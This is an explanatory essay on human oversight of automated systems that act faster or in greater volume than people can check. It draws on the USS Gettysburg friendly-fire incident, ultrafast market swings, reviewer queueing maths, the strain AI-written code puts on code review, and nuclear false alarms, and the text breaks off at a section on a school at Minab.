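# Human oversight of decisions when automated systems operate faster than people can check them

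## The decision cycle and the checks made at each stage

Human oversight of an automated system means that people can see what the system is doing, judge whether it should be doing it, and stop or correct it if not. Hospitals, armies, stock exchanges and software companies rely on some version of it. They developed most of their methods, such as a second signature or a supervisor's approval, for decisions that took people minutes, hours or days. Many automated systems now work at machine speed, which means that people can't check every action before it takes effect, either because they can't respond in time or because there are more actions than reviewers can handle.

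Dividing a decision into stages helps show where a check could go. The usual division is the decision cycle, also known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means collecting information, and orienting means interpreting it using experience, models and expectations. A person or an automated system then chooses a course of action and carries it out.

### One radar contact

Suppose a warship's radar shows an aircraft closing on the ship at night, and the crew has to work out whether it is hostile. In the US Navy, the crew does this in the combat information centre, the room from which they fight the ship. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes a typical centre as having over 20 consoles and up to eight display formats, with critical data written by hand on a whiteboard or notepad.

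The crew starts by gathering cues. Liebhaber and Feher summarise studies of Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs. The studies found 18 cues, of which a participant typically used 6 to 13. Six mattered most, in this order: where the aircraft came from, its response to the identification friend or foe system (IFF, which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio), intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a civilian air lane, and the signature of its radar.

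Those cues mean little until someone has a guess about what the aircraft is. Participants began with a template, such as "commercial airliner", which included expected values for each cue and a baseline threat rating. A single unexpected value among the top six cues often changed the rating, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone dropped the template and tried another. Although they were experienced, participants fitted the unexpected data into their original template, and in about 36% of the cases with such data they offered an explanation for it.

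The next stages are the decision to fire or hold and the act itself, after which somebody has to watch the missile in case the crew needs to call it off.

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg went through these stages and mistakenly fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets within about a minute. The ship was running air defence for an American carrier group under attack from Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, and the jets were returning to the carrier. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

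The ship's observations were unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that its IFF kept failing, sometimes by showing stale information, as did Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also cut back its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The crew then misread the information they had. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that investigators blamed a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The captain decided to shoot, which investigators judged wrong given the "totality of information available". Feedback after the missiles were launched did not bring a prompt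 correction. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

A person approved the shots, but the machinery did much of the observing. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and for missing red flags. The U.S. Navy's own summary focuses more on human failings, citing too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up and insisting. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports another mistake of the same general kind, in which an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December 2026 through what the military called "incorrect targeting".

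Liebhaber and Feher also mention the opposite error, failing to identify a real threat, which the crew of the USS Stark made in the late 1980s. More checking can add to this risk, because a missile may hit the ship before the crew has finished.

### Where the cycle came from

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea, developed the OODA loop from his thinking about dogfights. He worked mostly through briefings, which he revised for two decades. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the official edition of his work, runs from an essay of September 1976 to a four-slide summary of June 1995. Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, but *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* notes that as late as 1989 he still described the steps as a straight line. He did not need a drawing of the loop until the 1990s, for the 1995 summary.

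Boyd treated speed as one way to attack an opponent's orientation. One of his charts, reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), advises fighters to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, to get inside the adversary's cycle, because events then outrun the opponent's ability to form a mental picture that matches them. This advice gives a real basis for what most people took from Boyd, that the faster side wins. But INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification of Boyd, and that seems right.

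In Boyd's 1995 diagram, observation feeds orientation, orientation feeds decision, decision feeds action, and the results feed back to observation. Boyd labels decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test". Orientation has five interacting parts: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis. The diagram is not a single loop, because two more arrows, both labelled "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation directly to observation and directly to action. What people already believe therefore guides what they observe, and can also lead them to act without an explicit decision, as when a practised pilot banks without deliberating.

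Because of that second shortcut, an organisation that checks only at the moment of decision will miss any action that follows directly from a reading of the situation. Blaha points out in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* that action feeds back directly only to observation, so the result of one action can improve the next decision only after someone has noticed it and made sense of it. The radio call from the jets was an observation that nobody turned into an order for nearly five minutes.

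*Speed versus Quickness* describes a thought experiment in which side B completes its decision cycle faster than side A, but A can follow how B is reading the situation and B cannot follow how A is reading it. A then controls the pace of events despite being slower, at least for as long as it keeps pressing that advantage. If the orientation is bad, speeding up the cycle only leads to the wrong action sooner, so the Gettysburg would still have shot at its own jets if it had been quicker.

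### What each check has to answer

Each stage has one question to answer, except orientation, which has two. The right-hand column of the table gives the function a machine can take over at each stage.

| Stage | Question for the check | Function a machine can perform |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Is the input true and current? | Acquiring information |
| Orient | Does the reading fit the input? | Analysing information |
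| Orient | What are people taking for granted? | Analysing information |
| Decide | Is this the right thing to do? | Selecting a decision |
| Act | Did the action do what people intended? | Carrying out the decision |

The two orientation questions are easy to confuse, and the Gettysburg case is a good reason to keep them separate. An unknown contact was approaching during a missile attack, so a reviewer who compared the classification "hostile" with the screen might well have accepted it. The mistake was in the underlying assumption that IFF was working and that a friendly jet would therefore show up as friendly. To catch it, someone had to ask what must be true for the screen to be believable.

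Approval is a separate check from identification, because a crew can identify an enemy aircraft correctly and still be wrong to shoot at it, for example if it is flying away or its wreckage would land on a town. An approver who considers only whether to shoot at an identified enemy carries forward every error made at the earlier stages. The last check comes too late to stop the action it examines, but it can stop the next one, which on that night was the second missile, about a minute behind the first.

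### Four functions that machines can take over separately

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into the four functions in the table and observes that designers can automate each to a different degree. This is the standard argument against the common habit of describing a system as either automated or not. On a warship, a radar that scans and tracks by itself automates the acquiring of information, and software that rates how threatening each track is automates analysis. Recommending that the crew engage a track is part of decision selection, and launching automatically is part of carrying out.

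Liebhaber and Feher built the second of these. Their rule-based program produced threat ratings from the cues, and its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced people at about 0.71, which was within the range of variation among the experts themselves. The program did not choose an action or fire a weapon, but it did work that a person would otherwise have done, and a crew using it would need some way to check it.

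The stages Parasuraman and colleagues describe match Boyd's closely but not exactly. They use "information analysis" to mean work like combining data and predicting where a track will go. Boyd's orientation includes that work, plus the experience and culture that a person draws on to recognize what kind of situation this is. A designer can try to automate the analysis and leave the rest of orientation to the crew.

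For decision selection, the three researchers used a scale of ten levels. At level one, the computer offers no help. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level ten, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

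The everyday terms are a coarser version of that scale. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act without their approval. A person is on the loop if the machine acts unless they intervene. A person is out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody is in a position to stop it.

These labels describe who holds the permission, but not whether that person has enough knowledge or time to use it. The captain of the Gettysburg was in the loop by any definition. A supervisor with a two-second veto is nominally on the loop, but is effectively out of it for most decisions that matter. The labels also fit single functions better than whole systems. A crew can be out of the loop while software merges radar tracks and in the loop for the decision to fire. Asking whether "the system" has a human in the loop is therefore not very useful unless you specify the function.

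### Does automation weaken orientation?

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes the best-known case for worrying about automation of the decision cycle. Johnson starts from Boyd's claim that observations have little meaning without orientation, and argues that machine learning finds patterns in past data, while war supplies sparse data, data that the enemy has tampered with, and situations that have never come up before. People cope with novelty by reasoning to the best explanation and by noticing the limits of their own thinking, which in Johnson's view machines cannot do. On this account, automation speeds up the rest of the cycle without providing the orientation it depends on. Confining machines to small tactical jobs helps little, Johnson argues, because tactical actions have strategic effects and the line between a machine's prediction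 and a person's judgement tends to blur. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, shares this concern and adds that several AI systems reinterpreting the same events, each with its own reliability, could create a new "digital fog of war".

The opposing view is that machines mostly take over the drudgery. Blaha notes that fields like cyber and space operations produce so much data that people depend on machines to condense it into something a human can take in. Parasuraman and colleagues were similarly more willing to automate gathering and analysing information than making high-risk choices. On this view, a crew that no longer has to watch 20 consoles can pay more attention to working out what is going on. Johnson accepts a fair amount of this, and lists reducing the data burden, monitoring many feeds and flagging unexpected patterns among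 the things AI could do well.

The disagreement is over whether sorting can be separated from interpreting, and there is a decent reason to doubt that it can. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system which selects what people see, without disclosing what it left out, has power over their "cognitive intake". A filter that drops a track as unimportant has already done some orienting. Blaha accepts this and goes further, proposing that machines have their own orientation stage, which includes models of the people they work with.

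Johnson's claims about what machines cannot do are the most outdated. They describe algorithms trained on fixed datasets for narrow tasks, which fits much military AI in 2022 but poorly describes the general-purpose models that followed. The point about data holds up better, since there is no record of past nuclear exchanges to learn from. The point about people holds up best. Under pressure, they tend to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). This gets worse, if anything, as the machine improves, because people who rarely have to assess the situation themselves get little practice at it.

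The Gettysburg incident provides evidence for both sides. The sailors on watch trusted equipment that had failed without their knowing. But a working identification friend or foe (IFF) system would have identified the jets correctly, so better equipment might have prevented the incident.

### What the cycle leaves out

The loop has obvious gaps as a model of how organisations behave. Jim Storr, a British officer, calculated that one loop would take an army division 36 hours or more, with at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster, and they did not wait to finish acting before they observed again. Storr argued that observing, orienting and acting go on all the time, while decisions come up occasionally. Other critics, whom Johnson summarises, say the concept is too vague to test and adds little outside air combat. Its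 defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy and never as a tested theory.

The simple loop also shows only one decision-maker, while a real organisation has many cycles running at once and at different speeds. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Boyd wrote that small units cycle quickly and senior commands slowly, and that the quick cycles must fit inside the "larger and slower rhythm" above them, or the whole loses its cohesion. This is useful for oversight because an overseer who cannot check a single engagement may still have time to change the rules under which the machine engages.

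The diagram's most awkward omission for this subject is time, since its arrows have no durations. Boyd talked about tempo constantly, but as Blaha observes, his diagram does not represent it. Brehmer and other researchers have tried to fix this, and Brehmer's 2005 version adds delays to the loop. Without delays, the diagram can show where a check belongs, but not whether anyone could finish it before the missile launches.

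## How much checking fits in the time available

People can have too little time to check an automated system's decisions in two ways. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and the crew needs 40 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. The crew has a latency shortfall, meaning that the action is due before a person can respond. Now suppose a hospital's software proposes 1,000 changes to prescriptions a day. Any of them could wait until the evening, but the pharmacists can only check 300 a day. The hospital has a volume shortfall, meaning that there are more actions than reviewers can check, even though each one could wait.

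Enough extra pharmacists would clear the hospital's prescriptions, but ten extra officers wouldn't help the ship, because each would need the same 40 seconds and they would probably slow each other down. To fix a latency shortfall, people have to either delay the action or decide before the emergency what the machine may do on its own. A volume shortfall leaves more options, such as adding reviewers, shortening the checks or deciding that some actions don't need checking.

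### How fast people and machines respond

A healthy young adult takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is the simplest response that psychologists measure. With several lights and a button for each, people take longer because they have to work out which light came on and pick the matching button.

Recognising what a situation means takes longer still. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically react. (This Johnson is the physicist Neil Johnson, not the one who wrote about automating the OODA loop.)

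The same paper describes a computer chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds, and a transatlantic cable that a company was laying to save traders 5 milliseconds.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Chip prepares a trade | 0.00074 milliseconds |
| Time the new cable saves | 5 milliseconds |
| Person presses a button when a light comes on | 250 milliseconds |
| Grandmaster recognises checkmate | 650 milliseconds |
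| Person notices a cue and reacts | 1,000 milliseconds |

The chip could prepare almost 900,000 trades, one after another, before the grandmaster saw that she had lost. All the human figures in the table make people look faster than they usually are, because they are for an alert person who is already looking at the right thing and only has to recognise it. A considered judgement takes at least seconds and often minutes, as with the delayed order to cease fire aboard the USS Gettysburg.

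### Price swings that nobody could have stopped

Neil Johnson's group looked for events on this timescale in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. They found 18,520 of these events, or at least a dozen per trading day. The crash and the spike that they illustrate each lasted 25 milliseconds, a tenth of the time it takes to press a button. Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

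The researchers also found that the sizes of swings lasting longer than a second followed a power law, the regular relation between small and large moves that markets show over longer periods. The fit broke down as they included shorter swings, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the point where people drop out and machines trade only with each other. They suggest the threshold is lower for crashes because most traders own shares and so react to a fall as fast as they can.

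Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m price moves and choose among 2^(m+1) strategies. When strategies outnumber traders, few traders pick the same one, their trades partly cancel out, and price fluctuations grow with the square root of N. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so they use little history and have few strategies to choose from. Many of them then buy or sell at the same moment, and fluctuations grow in proportion to N. Quadrupling the number of traders doubles the fluctuations in the first market and quadruples them in the crowded one. Johnson calls such a group of programs a "cyber mob" in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami's announcement of the study.

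The count is solid, but the explanation that people drop out is weaker. It relies on a resemblance between the timing of price swings and the timing of a chess player's thoughts, which could easily be a coincidence. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, offer a more ordinary explanation. They applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Typically, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the swing began, and the biggest jumps came with small amounts of trading. They conclude that many swings probably happen when traders cancel standing orders and briefly leave so few that an ordinary purchase or sale moves the price a long way. Both people and machines can cause such swings.

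A single day also inflates the rise between 2014 and 2021. On 28 January 2021 there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze (a rush by people who had bet against a share to buy it back).

For oversight, the length of a price swing matters more than its disputed cause, because nobody can intervene in one that lasts 25 milliseconds. The market doesn't reliably correct the price by itself either. Henrichs and colleagues found that after most swings the price initially stayed at the extreme it had reached. The much larger crash of 6 May 2010 took about five minutes, which was slow enough for people to take part in it. The cause does matter for choosing which automatic protection to set up beforehand. If crowding causes the swings, adding traders that use different strategies could help, as Johnson and colleagues propose, but this would do little if the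 cause is a shortage of standing orders.

### A thousand actions a day

A system doesn't have to be especially fast to propose more actions than people have time to check. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions a day, evenly around the clock, and a proper check of each takes 30 minutes. Checking them all would take 500 person-hours a day, which means about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, working without a break. With eight-hour shifts, the organisation would need 63 reviewers every day.

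Checking 1,000 actions a day for 30 minutes each would take about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, and most organisations would have far fewer. With five, each action gets 7.2 minutes, or about a quarter of a proper check. With one, it gets 86 seconds. The five could instead spend the full 30 minutes on each of 240 actions a day and leave the other 760 unchecked. Checking every action briefly makes sense if most errors are visible at a glance. If errors are harder to find, it makes sense to check fewer actions fully, provided somebody can tell beforehand which ones are dangerous.

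A system's ability to identify its own doubtful cases can therefore matter as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY, which measures how much human review an AI system needs to reach a given reliability. Two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same 76% target. In the invented example, that would mean 392 checks a day instead of 296, or an extra 48 person-hours.

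*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing what AI systems submit to reviewing institutions, includes a proof that if submissions grow at a steady compound rate and review capacity stays fixed, either the share that people review must fall towards zero or the backlog must grow without limit. If the machine in the example doubled its output every year, the five careful reviewers would cover 24% of it in the first year, 12% in the second and 3% in the fourth.

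### Why reviewers need spare time

Twenty-one reviewers are enough only if each new action arrives just as one of them becomes free. In practice, actions arrive in bunches, so some have to wait. At other times reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't use that time to get ahead on the next rush.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and checks whose lengths vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a check begins, measured in check-times, is:

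u / (1 − u)

In the model, the chance that a new request finds exactly n others ahead of it, including the one the reviewer is working on, is (1 − u) × uⁿ. The average number ahead is therefore u/(1 − u). Each takes one check-time on average to clear, so the average wait is u/(1 − u) check-times.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, in check-times | Average wait if a check takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
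| 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 70% | 2.3 | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 hours |

At 100% the queue never stops growing. If every check took exactly 30 minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would climb just as steeply.

A team with a shared queue does better, since a request only has to wait if everyone is busy. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions), applies the standard formula for teams to people who approve what agents do. The average wait is P/(cμ − λ), where c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of checks each can finish in an hour, λ is the number of requests per hour, and P is the chance that a new request has to wait. In the invented example, λ is about 41.7 and μ is 2. With 21 reviewers, the average wait is nearly three hours. With 25, it is about two minutes, but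 reviewers are idle for an average of a sixth of their time. Cutting four reviewers to reduce that idle time would bring back the wait of nearly three hours.

Slack also matters because people perform worse when they are too busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Those operators supervised vehicles, so the exact threshold may not apply to people who review documents or code. If it did, the example would need 30 reviewers on duty instead of 21.

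When reviewers can't keep up with the number of decisions, the queue can grow so long that they reach each decision too late. Suppose a bank can easily reverse a payment during the first hour, but the queue for review is three hours long. Every payment is eventually reviewed, but only after that hour has passed. *SARC* would have designers compare the expected wait with the time left to undo the action, and treat the action as refused if nobody can review it in time. This is a sensible rule, although it shifts the burden to whoever needed the payment to go through.

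### How many machines one person can supervise

The same arithmetic works the other way round, starting with one overseer and asking how many machines that person can manage. Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how much attention a robot demands, and the usual formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

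Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably while the person ignores it. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working acceptably again. If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the person can attend to nine others in the meantime, for a total of ten robots.

The formula makes five assumptions, none of which holds very well. It assumes that the robots are alike, that they work on separate tasks, that they ask for help one at a time, that the person notices each request immediately, and that an intervention takes the same time however many robots there are.

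Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested the idea with simulated robots searching for targets among obstacles. The researchers first tried to measure neglect time in advance, as how long a robot could run before it got stuck. Their estimates were far too high because users often saw trouble coming and redirected the robot early. Users also distrusted the robots and gave them shorter errands than the robots could have handled. So the researchers switched to measuring how long a robot actually stayed active after each command.

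Olsen and Wood also argue that interaction time should rise with the number of robots. Before giving a command, a person has to look over all the robots and choose one, remember what that robot was doing, and work out what has gone wrong. The first two steps take longer as the group grows. At some point the person has no attention to spare, and another robot adds nothing or even makes the result worse because it needs attention too.

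The most important correction for oversight came from Cummings and Mitchell, who added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. Waiting time covers the queue for the operator's attention and the time before the operator notices a problem. If the nine-minute robot typically waits two minutes for help, the fan-out drops from ten to four. In their simulation of one person supervising four drones attacking air defences, including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67%. The largest part of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, when operators didn't realise that a drone needed them, which can last from seconds to minutes.

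Waiting still cut the estimated number of drones one operator could handle by 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator managed by exception, stepping in only to stop or change something. This arrangement should have removed most of the queue, but operators still failed to notice problems. Putting a person on the loop therefore saves less attention than the simple formula predicts. Cummings and Mitchell present even their corrected figure as an upper limit, so the number of drones someone could safely run may be lower.

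People who run several AI agents at once face a version of the same problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who is available only some of the time and divides their attention among several agents. Each agent lacks a piece of information that it can either search for or ask the person for. While it waits for a reply, it can work on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, so a delay sets it back less than it does a robot stuck behind a tree.

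But better agents don't always raise the fan-out. An agent that finishes the same job in half the time needs review twice as often, which lowers its neglect time. If its owner gives it bigger jobs instead, it produces more work to check, and the interaction time goes up. The fan-out improves only if checking time grows more slowly than the time the agent can be trusted alone.

### Code review in 2025 and 2026

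Software development provides the best evidence of what happens when AI produces more than people can review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. AI tools have made writing changes much faster, but people still do most of the reading.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises figures on more than 10,000 developers, published in 2025 by Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and the average pull request was 154% larger.

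Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, using data on 22,000 developers. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times its earlier level. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, and teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. These numbers don't continue the 2025 series, since the two reports cover different sets of companies. Comparing a team with its own past also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over two years, and Faros has a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, these limitations probably don't account for all of such a large increase in review time.

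Longer review times could mean that reviewers are reading more carefully or that nobody has started reading. LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), from another vendor, separates the two, using 8.1 million pull requests. It gives times at the 75th percentile, the point that three-quarters of pull requests come in under:

| Who wrote the change | Wait before review starts | Review itself |
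|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 1,055 minutes | 382 minutes |
| Person with AI help | 496 minutes | 194 minutes |
| Person without AI | 201 minutes | 252 minutes |

Most of the extra delay for agents' work is waiting time. This suggests a queue but doesn't prove one, because reviewers may put off changes that are large, unfamiliar and have no particular owner. The middle row is more worrying because, at the same percentile, changes written with AI help were 2.6 times as long as those written without it, yet their reviews took less time. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning for major problems instead of reading everything, which is how an unacknowledged volume shortfall would look from outside.

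Reviewers' own accounts support this. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of the survey respondents, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who felt overwhelmed may have been more likely to respond. The survey also found no significant change in how often code was merged before someone who wanted to review it could do so, which seems at odds with the rise in unreviewed merges that Faros reports.

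Respondents who used AI to help them review mostly thought it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet they found it no easier to keep up than other respondents did, and were slightly more likely to be struggling. Newman and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people with too much to review turn to AI for help. The tools may therefore still be useful, but the finding suggests that, as of the summer of 2026, they weren't enough to let reviewers keep up.

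Reviews of AI-written code may also take more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The increase is small compared with the growth in volume, but it is evidence against the hope that better code will soon end the shortage of review time.

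*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything breaks. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long items have been in the queue, the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that AI laboratories publish "two clocks": how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it.

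Faros disagrees with adding reviewers, which it says treats the symptom, and would rather make AI tools produce better code. This could work up to a point, since cutting the time it takes to check code from 30 minutes to 15 has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. But if the tools then write twice as much code, the reviewers will have as much checking to do as before.

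## Checking what was observed

A reviewer who has seven minutes for a job that needs thirty must choose what to check. The input is a good place to start because every later check depends on it. The identification system on the USS Gettysburg sometimes showed stale information, and the crew couldn't have fixed that by reading the screen more carefully.

### Five checks on an input

Checking the source means tracing information back to whoever or whatever first produced it. A radar echo, an informant's tip and an old database entry can all appear on a screen as the same red dot, though they deserve different amounts of trust. Chatbots make it easier to lose track of where information came from. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a US special operations analyst whose chatbot made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged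 ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Tracing the claim back would have shown that it wasn't based on any observation.

An age check compares the time since an observation with the time it takes for the thing observed to change. A jet's position is useless after a few seconds, while a bridge may stay in place for a century. Age is counted from the date of the observation. If a clerk copies details from a 2013 photograph into a database in 2025, the entry looks new but the information is already 12 years old.

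Two reports are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. Two newspapers quoting the same official aren't independent, and neither are two screens fed by the same computer.

Computers can detect many kinds of tampering by using a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The recipient repeats the calculation, and a different answer means something changed on the way. Since a forger could also recalculate the checksum, important messages need a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Neither method shows that the message was true when the sender wrote it. An enemy could have fooled the sensor, for example with a decoy that gives off the right amount of heat.

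The last and hardest of the five checks is for missing information. Nothing on the screen prompts it, and reviewers have to know which reports should have arrived. The lack of a report from a sensor is evidence that nothing happened only if the sensor was working and would have detected the event.

### When a second alarm adds nothing

Independent confirmation of an alarm matters because even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given occasion is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. When it goes off, the chance of an attack is only about 1%.

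To see this, imagine a million occasions. There are 100 attacks, of which the sensor detects 99. On the other 999,900 occasions, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are therefore real. Now add a second and a third sensor of the same quality, each of which makes its mistakes independently, and count only the occasions when all of them go off:

| Independent alarms | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
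|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. If the second alarm repeats the first, it goes off on the same 10,098 occasions, and the chance of an attack stays at 1%.

Partly independent sensors are more common, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the second sensor repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same weather triggers both. When both sound an alarm, an attack is then about 5% likely, instead of the 50% for fully independent sensors. An organisation therefore can't multiply the two error rates until it has tested whether the sensors fail at the same time.

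The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If the first sensor goes off and an independent second one doesn't, the chance of an attack falls back to 1 in 10,000.

The least certain number in this calculation is the prior, the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to 50%. Nobody has the data to determine the right prior for nuclear war, so two careful officers could see the same alarm and reasonably disagree about what it means.

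### Nuclear warning

The United States uses two kinds of sensor to detect missile attacks. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, officers look for confirmation from both before they treat an attack as real. Because the sensors rely on different physics, the same accident is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. For example, in October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, which produces no exhaust heat that a satellite could detect.

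The drawback of waiting for radar to confirm an attack is that it leaves less time to respond. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and radar would not have detected it for roughly the first ten. A missile from a submarine near the coast could have arrived in about ten minutes. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote in a memoir that the president had to decide on retaliation three to seven minutes after a Soviet launch. On these figures, the president would have had to decide before radar could confirm an attack by land-based missiles.

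On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the joint US and Canadian air defence command), the headquarters of the American bomber force and the Pentagon all showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computers, so the screens were all repeating the same error and their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found no missiles, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

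The false alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages over the lines, in the same format as an attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. On 3 June, displays at the bomber headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, many more, which would have left perhaps ten minutes before the first ones landed. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers followed no sensible pattern, different command posts were seeing different attacks, and the sensors reported nothing. The computer scientist Alan Borning later criticised the lack of an error-detecting code in these messages. The kind of check used to detect tampering would have caught the error in a fraction of a second.

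On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Missiles launched from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, took about five minutes to report a false alarm. He did so partly because he distrusted the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

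Petrov also knew that the ground radars showed no missiles. At first this was weak evidence against an attack, since the radars couldn't detect missiles that were still below the horizon. The five reported launches were also weak evidence of an attack, because they came from one system monitoring one patch of sky, and whatever caused the first false report could easily cause the next four.

A second kind of sensor would have protected against the 1983 error if officers had waited for its reading. Two kinds of sensor weren't enough in 1979 and 1980, because the faults were in the computers that passed warnings to the command posts. It helped that officers could bypass those computers and ask the sensor stations. Two sources are independent only if each has a separate route all the way from the event to the reader's screen.

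### The school at Minab

Petrov had minutes to check a report, but the people who maintained the American target list for Iran had about ten years to notice that one of the buildings on it was a school.

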